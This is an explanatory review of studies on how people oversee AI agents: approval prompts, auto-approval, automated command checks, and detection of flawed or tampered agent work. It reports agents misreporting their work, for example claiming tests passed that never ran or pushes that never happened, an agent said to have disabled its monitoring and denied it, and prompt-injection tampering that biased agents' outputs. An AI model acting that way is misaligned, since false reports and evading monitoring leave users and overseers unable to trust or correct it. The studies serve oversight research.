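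Poor prompts can also lead people to stop reading them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking for permission, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

### Summaries that depart from the work

When a task ends, the user may read only the agent's summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares what agents planned, did and reported in 5,851 real coding sessions containing 355,942 actions. Software logged the actions, so the researchers could check the agents' reports against a record the agents hadn't written.

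On average, a summary referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. A language model that saw only the summary scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 when reconstructing which types of action the agent had taken.

These figures make the summaries look worse than they are, because the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median summary made four claims, so even an entirely honest summary of that length could cover no more than 7% of the actions. Few users want to read about every file the agent opened. It matters more whether the summary leaves out something important, and an average over all actions can't show that.

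The comparison with the plan is more revealing. Agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. To see whether summaries reflected these changes, the researchers reduced the plan, the log and the summary to sequences of six action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then calculated

repair = (share of the summary's sequence found in the plan) − (share found in the log)

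Suppose an agent planned to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but read another file instead of running the tests. If its summary claims all three planned steps, all of the summary matches the plan but only two thirds of it matches the log. The repair score is the difference, one third. A positive score means that the summary matches the plan better than it matches what the agent did.

The median repair score was zero, so summaries didn't generally favour the plan. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its summary tended to resemble the plan (a correlation of 0.55 across 2,327 sessions). Some of this correlation may come from how departure and repair are measured, because both measures depend on the log. A log that matches the plan poorly may match almost any summary poorly.

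Individual cases of false reporting don't depend on that formula. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched through the test files and never run them. A user could easily mistake that claim for a passed check. Another agent reported pushing its changes to a shared server, but the log contained no such action.

The researchers compared 99 claims with the logs by hand and found support for only 36. They had chosen the 99 from claims that simple text matching couldn't settle, so this isn't the accuracy rate for summaries in general. A language model judging the same claims accepted 66, including 37 that the researchers had rejected. Using a second model to check an agent's summary may therefore give false reassurance.

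An agent may also be wrong about its own work without detecting the error. In the incidents and demonstrated attacks studied by Zhong and colleagues, 68% of the agents whose reaction was known carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, 21% apologised and 11% gave a false account. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that an agent had removed a monitoring tool and then told the user it hadn't.

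### How similar is this to browsing the web?

An agent's user resembles the browser users in the earlier studies. Most people who ask an agent to book travel aren't security experts, and they are thinking about the trip. They may also see the same kind of message many times. A user who had to approve every action in Yan's simulated day would answer 18 prompts, nearly four times the daily number of warnings in Vance and colleagues' field experiment.

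Serious harm is probably rare as well. Only 0.3% of the actions in the coding sessions matched a list of commands that are hard to reverse, and many of those were presumably intended. Harm may become rarer as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model is significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions or lose data. If agents prompt users just as often, a larger share of the prompts will be false alarms, as most certificate warnings were. The findings on habituation and divided attention therefore seem likely to apply to agents' prompts too, although most of the evidence about agents' failures comes from coding.

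But users choose their agent and, unlike a phishing site, it is usually trying to help them. Distrusting everything it does would make it less useful, so people need to judge individual actions. The exception is prompt injection, which played a part in 21 of the 290 reports and can lead an agent with a good record to follow a stranger's instructions. The user may also have to bear the loss. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* tells users they are responsible for what the agent does, including unexpected purchases.

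Harm can also build up over many steps. The insurance and the lounge pass each cost less than the ride, but together they cost $37, more than the ride. Similarly, if each action independently had a 0.1% chance of causing harm (an invented figure), a session with 59 actions would have a 5.7% chance of causing harm at least once. A prompt about a single action doesn't show the combined cost or risk.

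On the web, too, sites could produce some of the signals people used to judge them. Fraudulent shops copied logos, and picture-in-picture attacks imitated the address bar. But the real address bar was outside the page, where a site couldn't change it. An agent's summary may appear in the same panel as records and prompts that software produced, with little to distinguish them. Users would need to know whether the agent or the software produced each one to decide how much to trust it.

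Finally, the user may never see the website's own signals. If they are doing something else while the agent books the ride, they won't notice a strange address or a shabby page. Google's agent doesn't see the whole page either, because Chrome withholds embedded content, such as advertisements, from sites unrelated to the task. Chrome scans for scams and prompt injection while the agent works, and software may well do this better than people who rarely checked the address bar. But if the scan misses a fake booking site and the agent doesn't recognise it either, the user may see only a summary with the ride listed as booked.

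## How well do people judge an agent's requests for approval?

People nearly always say yes when an agent asks for permission. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But when it presents a plan for a piece of work, they reject it 39% of the time.

Many users also arrange to be asked less often. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule letting it run at least some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed a program such as Python, which can run almost any code, so Anthropic considers those rules practically equivalent to allowing every command. If both figures are shares of all active users, as their total of about 48%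 suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic suggests that many users click "approve" by reflex, but it also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, even a perfect reviewer would approve most requests.

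Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and two users each deny 30, so both have an approval rate of 97%. The first denies 9 of the harmful requests and 21 of the harmless ones, which gives a d′ of about 3.3. The second denies 30 at random, which will probably stop none of the harmful ones and gives a d′ of zero.

People reject 39% of plans, so they don't simply agree to whatever Claude Code proposes. But the rejection rate doesn't show good judgement either, because someone may reject a safe plan when they would rather do the work another way.

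An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that users approved 93% of prompts. If Anthropic measured both figures the same way, the share of prompts that users denied fell from 7% to 3%. That could be because Claude made fewer objectionable requests or because users read them less closely.

### One dangerous command per session

To measure how well people judge requests, researchers need to know which requests are harmful. Anthropic ran a controlled experiment in which it knew this, with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about how they answered permission prompts.

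Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The vendor recorded each tester's answer, and Anthropic compared the answers with the decisions of its automated check, an AI model that reviews commands in place of the user.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89%). The rest of this table follows from how often the two disagreed, which Anthropic also reported.

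| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the check could have stopped a command, the two together would have caught 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than the check alone.

That is partly because the testers blocked so few commands of any kind. But they also did worse on the commands that the check missed, blocking only 5% of them, compared with 15% of those it caught. Chance would rarely produce such a difference. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands it missed.

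This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with the check in place. But if the check handled most requests and passed on only a few doubtful ones, people might read those more carefully, or they might assume that the check had already caught anything serious and read them less carefully.

### Why did so few people refuse?

People got worse at blocking dangerous commands as their sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of those that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The check's performance didn't change with session length.

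Habituation would produce this pattern. If the decline was steady over 50 prompts, each prompt lowered the odds of a refusal by about 2.7%, the same figure that Vance and colleagues found for phone permission warnings whose appearance never changed. The match is partly luck, since "early" and "50 or more" are loose categories. Anthropic also doesn't say how it decided when each tester would see the dangerous prompt. Unless the timing was random, the testers who saw the prompt late may have differed from the others, for instance by clicking through prompts faster.

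Habituation within the session can't be the whole explanation, though, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. They may not have recognised the danger. But people do much better when they are looking for threats. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. The average player missed about a third of the threats, whereas Anthropic's testers missed 86%.

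Not all of the players' success reflected skill. Although 35.2% of them caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. The players had also chosen to play a game about dangerous commands, and probably knew more about them than the average tester. Still, the game suggests that many people can recognise dangerous commands when they expect to see them.

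The players had good reason to expect threats, because threats made up about 34% of the commands. Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a whole session. People often miss rare things, and *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines results from 29 publications on visual search to examine why. In visual search tasks, people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag or a tumour in a scan. The paper compares performance when targets appeared about half the time with performance when they appeared in 1% to 30% of cases.

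When targets were rare, people became much less willing to say that they had seen one, but their ability to tell when a target was present (d′) didn't change consistently. They became even more reluctant when they were told after every answer whether they had been right, and most of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there. An agent's user may similarly learn to expect no harm each time they approve a command and nothing goes wrong.

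Caruso and colleagues' findings suggest another explanation for the decline during Anthropic's sessions. After dozens of harmless prompts, testers may have concluded that dangerous ones were very rare and become more willing to approve everything. If they denied 3% of harmless prompts early on and 0.5% later (invented figures), their d′ stayed at about 0.9 while the share of dangerous commands they blocked fell from 17% to 5%. However, findings about X-rays may not apply to commands, and Caruso and colleagues found signs that small studies with dramatic results were more likely to be published.

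The earlier suggestion was that people might judge an agent's requests better if they saw fewer harmless ones. The visual search results suggest that people would then deny more of the harmful requests, but mainly because they would deny all requests more readily.

### How much weight can the experiment bear?

We can't calculate the testers' d′ because Anthropic doesn't report how often they denied harmless commands. If they denied 1% of them, their d′ was about 1.2. If they denied 3%, it was about 0.8, and if they denied 13.6%, it was zero. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) avoids this problem because its 80 volunteers judged both unsafe and legitimate requests. That study tested redesigned prompts and is covered later.

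The experiment also doesn't give a false-alarm rate for the automated check. Anthropic had tested an earlier version on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and that version blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. So the check in the experiment probably wasn't blocking commands indiscriminately, though the earlier test used a different version and different commands.

The testers also weren't working on their own projects. A command that would wreck someone's files does little damage in an environment built for a study, so testers had less reason to be careful. The bank study by Schechter and colleagues suggests how much this can matter. Among people playing a role with test accounts, 63% entered a password despite the full-page warning, compared with 36% of those using their own accounts. The groups were small, and the difference was not statistically significant when the researchers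 left out role-players whose instructions mentioned security.

If the test environment made Anthropic's testers careless to the same degree, people working on their own projects would have blocked between 23% and 32% of the dangerous commands, depending on whether we scale up the rate or the odds. This adjustment is rough and comes from a very different task, but it suggests that the setting alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

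It's also unclear how much the testers knew about programming. The article calls them professional testers, but a chart caption quoted in Willison's (2026) blog post of the same title, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, calls them "paid developers". Anthropic doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge whether a typical developer should have recognised them, or whether the check was built specifically to block commands of that kind.

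Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It published the experiment in an article announcing that the automated check would become the default for most individual and team plans. In the same article, it said the check lets the agent work longer without interruption. An outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions, but no independent group appears to have repeated the study. Willison agreed that constant approval prompts don't keep people safe, but pointed out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

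Some evidence from real work is consistent with the experiment. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used an AI model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions where users approved actions themselves and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

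These users had real projects at stake, but they weren't randomly assigned to the two modes. People doing risky work may prefer to approve each action themselves, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how common serious harm was overall.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Given the experiment's results, that advice makes sense only if people review a few important actions much more carefully than the testers reviewed a long series of prompts, and the experiment didn't test whether they do.

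### How software practitioners say they decide

The experiment recorded what people did but not why. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. The researchers interviewed 18 people who used agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and based a survey on their answers. Of the 115 practitioners who completed the survey, the 107 who had noticed agents asking for permission answered the questions about those requests.

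Of those 107, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. People tended to rely on rules of thumb about the type of action, its scope and whether it fitted the task, instead of working out everything a request might do. The table lists some of the most common rules.

| What respondents said | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|
| More likely to grant read-only access | 98% |
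| More likely to grant requests in a controlled or isolated environment | 82% |
| Less likely to let the agent delete files | 69% |
| Less likely to grant requests that don't fit the task | 67% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 62% |
| Would never grant full administrator access | 56% |

Following these rules should raise d′, because an action that deletes files or has nothing to do with the task is more likely to be harmful. But people can apply the rules only if the prompt makes clear what the action will do, and many prompts don't. The second row also supports the objection that Anthropic's testers relaxed because they were in a test environment.

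People may not follow their own rules consistently. In the survey, 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, yet 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. These were different people in different settings, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But the survey answers are themselves somewhat inconsistent. Although 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, only 48% said they read requests carefully, and 34% admitted that they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the last figure is probably too low because it is self-reported.

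The sample may also overrepresent people with strong views about permissions, because the researchers recruited through professional contacts, social media and online communities. All the participants worked in software, so the findings may not apply to people outside the field who approve purchases or emails. They probably know less about how agents work, but may find it easier to see what a $35 payment will do than what a shell command will do.

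The people interviewed approved requests for many different reasons. One had worried about permissions at first, but kept seeing similar requests and "stopped caring". Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Others came to trust a particular agent after using it for a while, and 57% of survey respondents said trust in the tool or its maker made them more likely to grant a request.

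Refusals can be just as ambiguous. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking but carried on with the task in another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach was consistent with their refusals. They may have meant to rule out the whole approach, while the software applied each refusal to a single action.

Salerno and colleagues argue that agents that learn from past decisions when to ask shouldn't treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline. If someone approves 40 requests in a row while hurrying to finish, an agent that counts those approvals as evidence of trust may stop asking about similar actions, including ones the user would have refused when less rushed.

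## Do people notice when an agent's work is wrong or has been tampered with?

Unlike an approval prompt, finished work often doesn't make the user stop and decide, because it tends to look complete whether or not it is right. The user has to choose how closely to inspect it. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), 73 experienced users considered failures such as an agent overstepping its authority or misreporting what it had done. The failures they rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.

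People who had experienced a failure thought it was easier to notice than people who hadn't. Experience may help, but people can only report failures they noticed, so someone whose agent failed without their knowledge would say they had never experienced it. Experiments in which researchers plant errors avoid this problem.

### Code that passed its checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent to complete six short programming tasks. The researchers controlled the agent's code. In two tasks it was correct, in two it had an obvious fault that made an automatic check fail, and in two it had a hidden defect but passed the check.

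Participants had to get a pass on a check before handing in their work. But the instructions said that the check covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement. Participants could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). This is a demanding measure, because being suspicious of everything isn't enough to score well. The rate depended heavily on the defect. In a billing task, 9 of 12 people fixed agent code that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, but in a scheduling task, only 1 of 12 fixed code that merged back-to-back classes.

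Like the browser padlock, the passed check conveys something true but narrow, and people treat it as evidence of something broader. One participant said of the check and some test cases, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." Unlike most browser users, these participants had received an explanation of the signal's limits at the start of the study. Every group received it, so the study can't show whether it helped some of them, but it clearly wasn't enough.

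In this study, a pass was also weak evidence that the code was correct. The agent's first version passed in four of the six tasks but was defective in two of those four. A pass therefore lowered the chance of a defect only from two in three to one in two. A pass would be more reassuring in everyday work if most of an agent's code were correct or most of its defects made the check fail.

### Most people checked, but often not the right thing

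Participants rarely relied on the required check alone. The table shows how far they got in the 71 tasks with hidden defects.

| What people did | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Made at least one further check | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects without going through all these stages.

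The most common failure was checking the code only in ways that were unlikely to expose the billing defect. In 23 tasks, people did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. A good test was to enter a charge and an equal refund, because the total should then be zero. In five tasks, people produced evidence of the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

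A company that only recorded whether employees had done any extra checking would have concluded that they reviewed 92% of this defective code. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably show who would fix a defect, but people who fixed one spent more of the task not typing (62%, compared with 43% for those who missed it), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

They also spent longer on the task, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. Some of the extra time was probably spent repairing the defect after people found it.

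Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### Confident and wrong

People were usually confident when they missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when people fixed the hidden defect and 4.12 when they didn't. Someone who double-checked only the work they felt unsure about would have left most of these defects in place.

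Between rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. They then fixed 51% of the hidden defects, up from 28%, but their average confidence on these tasks hardly changed (4.17 before, 4.09 after). They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were more often relevant and they interpreted the results better.

Practice may explain some of this improvement. Participants may also have worked out that the study contained traps, as one of them said. People using an agent at work aren't usually shown so clearly that their last few jobs contained hidden mistakes.

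Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more informative than asking how confident they were. The sixteen participants who fixed one hidden defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the defect they fixed. But finding a defect may have made them feel thorough afterwards. The ratings were also more useful for comparing one person's tasks than for comparing people, because people used the scale differently.

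A larger experiment found a similar mismatch between confidence and accuracy. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are statements in a program about what should be true when it runs. The programmers were right about 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, but reported similar confidence in both cases. If each judgement was a simple choice between correct and incorrect, these rates give a d′, a measure of how well people tell the two apart, of about 0.6. The programmers had some ability to spot bad assertions but leaned towards accepting them. Plain-language explanations did not help overall.

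### Did an obvious failure make people more careful?

Participants in the coding study fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects (50%) that came immediately after a task with an obvious fault, and 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that an obvious failure makes people look more closely, but that a single success may undo the effect.

Fading vigilance doesn't fully explain those numbers. When the hidden defect came before the obvious fault in a round, people fixed it 39% of the time. If the fault made them more careful and the effect then wore off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, not fallen to 9%. A correct result could have made people less careful than they were at the start, but the 9% comes from only six people, so it could also be low by chance.

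The difference between 50% and 9% was statistically significant both before and after adjusting for task difficulty, but the researchers still call it suggestive. Overall, an obvious failure didn't clearly help people fix the hidden defects that followed. They fixed 13 of 35 (37%), though the paper gives the rate as 40%, which doesn't match its own counts.

### Making the agent's work easier to inspect

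People might miss errors because an agent's trace is too long to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which browses the web and records its steps as text and screenshots.

In the first study, people used the existing display while the agent worked on several tasks. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and used an estimate. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

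The second study tested three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a specification. The specification listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with ticks beside the requirements the agent had met. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so these gaps may reflect the difficulty of the tasks.

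People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can have a sensible plan and still make a mistake carrying it out, for example by opening the right website and overlooking the relevant section. A flowchart can make the plan easier to understand while hiding that mistake.

For the third study, the researchers built a new interface based on the specification. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked it to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the new interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the paper's averages.

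| Result | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time taken to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The researchers reported effect sizes as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

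Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, an effect of 0.18 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94. People caught no more wrong answers than before, so the gain came entirely from rejecting two fewer correct answers. They caught errors about 41 seconds faster (an effect of −0.65), but that confidence interval also included zero.

The effect on confidence when people missed an error was 0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88. Its size is very uncertain because it rests on just 11 missed errors with each interface, but the pattern is worrying. People were noticeably less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than a right one with the ordinary trace, but about equally confident in both cases with the new interface. Their doubts therefore no longer helped them decide which answers to recheck.

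Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that wrongly confirmed requirements may have raised confidence because they were "a highly visible set of green checkmarks". The checkmarks looked like the results of a separate check, but the researchers had added them by hand, following the agent's own account. A requirement that the trace wrongly reported as met therefore still got a checkmark.

Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves to check the answer. The researchers think this may have narrowed the difference between the two interfaces. Several participants said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday use.

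### When someone has tampered with the agent

An agent may also give a wrong result because someone has manipulated it. In *"Are You Sure?"* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people recruited online each used agents for three of nine tasks, which included choosing a job candidate, writing a medical report and comparing travel options. The researchers had secretly tampered with what the agents read, what they had stored or the tools they used, so an agent might favour one candidate, leak private information or inflate a competitor's price.

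The agents ran on GPT-4o, and the attacks worked in 98.9% of the researchers' own tests with that model. Newer models may resist such attacks better, but that wouldn't help people notice the ones that succeed.

Each person received one of three warnings. The table shows how often people answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable.

| Warning | People in the analysis | Sensed a problem |
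|---|---|---|
| Static notice, shown once at the start | 183 | 8.6% |
| Persistent reminder beside each reply | 60 | 20.0% |
| Alert that interrupted when output was suspicious | 60 | 25.0% |

Fewer people correctly identified what was wrong (2.7% with the static notice and 17.2% with the interruptive alert). Only 24% of people had noticed the static notice, much as many browser users overlooked passive indicators.

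An unexplained change in group sizes weakens the comparison between warnings. The researchers report assigning people at random to groups of 101, 103 and 99, but their results use groups of 183, 60 and 60. If people in the final groups differed in other ways, those differences could account for some of the gap between warnings. The broader finding is less affected, because most people missed the attacks in all three groups.

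The paper's overall rates also seem to conflict. It reports that 8.6% of participants sensed an attack, but no whole number of people out of 183 gives that percentage, while 47 of the 549 tasks they completed does. Counting tasks across all groups gives 128 of 909, or 14.1%, which the paper also reports as an overall rate. Elsewhere it counts 85 of the 303 people (28%) as having perceived an attack, presumably in at least one of their three tasks.

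Every task contained an attack, so the study has no false-alarm rate and we can't calculate d′. An alert about suspicious output may lead people to say they noticed something unusual even if they didn't examine it. The rise in correct identification is better evidence that the alert helped, unless the alert's wording gave people part of the answer.

How much the alert helped depended on the task. Compared with the static notice, it raised the share of people who sensed a problem from 10% to 50% in a web search task and from 6% to 40% in a cover letter task. In the travel and email tasks, the share rose only from 8% or 9% to 15%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. People can see an odd spelling in a letter, but they have to look up a fare elsewhere to check it. Only about 20 people saw the alert in each task, so these figures are rough.

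The researchers also describe an "expert's paradox", in which people with technical expertise noticed fewer attacks than others. By the same count of tasks, experts sensed a problem in 44 of 357 (12%) and other people in 84 of 552 (15%). Chance could easily produce a difference that small. Even if the difference is real, it wouldn't contradict the coding study, where skilled programmers did better, because programming knowledge helps more with finding a defect in code than with noticing a biased comparison of fares.

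### Warnings that reassured people

Before the tasks, 75% of participants were very or extremely confident that they could identify problems in an AI system's output, but this confidence didn't predict success. Less confident participants sensed a problem in 8.9% of cases and more confident participants in 8.0%.

Some people who missed the attacks trusted AI systems more afterwards, especially if they had seen the reminder or the interruptive alert. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Li and colleagues conclude that people took the warnings as a sign of a well-designed system.

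The alert in this study appeared because the output was suspicious, so anyone who felt safer on seeing it drew the wrong conclusion about that output. The reaction has some logic, because if a system reliably warns about danger, the absence of a warning is reassuring. The same reasoning misled people in the green address bar study, who expected the browser to warn them about every fake site.

The study can't show how much of the extra trust came from the warnings, because everyone saw a warning of some kind. An agent that appears to finish three jobs successfully might earn trust even if people saw no warning.

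Li and colleagues also argue that people recognised which tasks were risky but failed to act on that knowledge. Participants rated the attack in the medical task as the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, yet sensed only 7.3% of the attacks there. But these ratings don't show that participants recognised the risk while they were working, because the paper's sample questionnaire told them about the manipulation before asking how severe it was.

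### Watching the agent as it works

People who supervise an agent throughout a task have more chances to intervene than people who see only the result. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 22 people and 16 websites, each containing one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. Participants used eight of the sites themselves. For the other eight, they watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing the task, and could let the recording continue to show approval or skip it to object.

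On 10 of the 16 sites, people avoided the manipulation more often when supervising. They avoided it equally often on four and less often on two. The paper reports an improvement on 14 of 16, but that includes the four ties. It also overstates what the supervisors contributed, because Operator avoided 11 of the manipulations on its own, and a supervisor who just let the recording run on those sites would have counted as a success.

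The other five sites are a better test, because there Operator had stopped to ask the user.

| Manipulative design | Avoided it when working alone | Avoided it when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Settings selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Optional registration presented as necessary | 40% | 25% |
| Relevant information disguised | 20% | 33% |

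Supervision helped on four of these five sites, but on three of the five, at least half the supervisors still failed to avoid the manipulation. Each percentage is based on only about 11 people, so the individual figures are very uncertain.

Part of the improvement came from general caution. Supervisors often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, even if they hadn't spotted the manipulation. The study used only manipulative sites, so it can't show how often supervisors would have stopped an agent on an honest one.

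Supervisors also noticed slightly less manipulation, reporting none 66% of the time, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Tang and colleagues found that supervisors focused on the path the agent chose and overlooked the rest of the page. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

The display made this harder to avoid because it showed the agent's written plan in one panel and its actions in another, and eight people described switching back and forth between them. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which left less attention for judging the page. One person accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, but later went back to the website, realised they might be a smaller size and said they wouldn't have chosen them.

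## How do people decide how much to hand over?

As people get used to an agent, they tend to let it do more without asking them first. This is sensible if they have seen that the agent is reliable, but they may instead have stopped paying attention. To tell which, researchers need to check whether people's trust changes with the agent's performance.

### More freedom and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) describes how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Full auto-approval lets the agent take every action without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned it on in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions, users turned it on in more than 40%.

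Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with around 10 sessions stopped it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts.)

One reading is that people become complacent and stop checking after hundreds of sessions without a disaster, much as the students in Vance and colleagues' field experiment refused fewer risky apps over time. Anthropic prefers another reading, that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. They might lose little safety by giving up the prompts, since Anthropic's testers later caught few dangerous commands when prompted to approve them.

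The rise in interruptions is weak evidence for the second reading. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concluded that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with mistakes. Some people stopped the agent because it was slow or because they already had what they needed. People gave corrections or missing technical context in 32% of interruptions. If that share is the same for new and experienced users, such interruptions rose only from 1.6% to 2.9% of turns.

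Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily probably trusted it more than most from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval by default, so some new users may not have changed the setting yet.

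The two averages may not describe the same people. Some experienced users may turn on auto-approval and never look, while others keep approving actions and interrupt often. A useful first check would be how often people interrupted in fully auto-approved sessions, but Anthropic doesn't report this.

A better test would follow the same people over time, on tasks of similar difficulty, and record which of the agent's actions were mistakes. If people become complacent with experience, they will stop a smaller share of the mistakes. If they are monitoring well, that share will hold steady or rise, and they will interrupt mainly when the agent is making a mistake. Researchers would also need to record how quickly people step in, because interrupting an agent after it has deleted a database is too late.

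Some of the data suggest that people do respond to reliability. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's staff doubled, while the average number of staff interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic's staff are not typical users.

### Trust that depends on the task

People may give an agent more freedom in some tasks than in others. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used an agent like OpenClaw. After each task they answered several questions on a scale from 1 to 5, and the table shows the average answers to three of them.

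| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students trusted the agent about equally with four of the tasks and clearly less with the email. High stakes alone can't explain this. The researchers considered the assignment check the riskiest task, because a mistake could mean handing in the wrong file, but the students trusted the agent with it about as much as with the schedule. For the assignment, the agent only recommended a file, which the students could check before submitting. The agent sent the email immediately, and the students couldn't take it back, though it went only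 to a test account.

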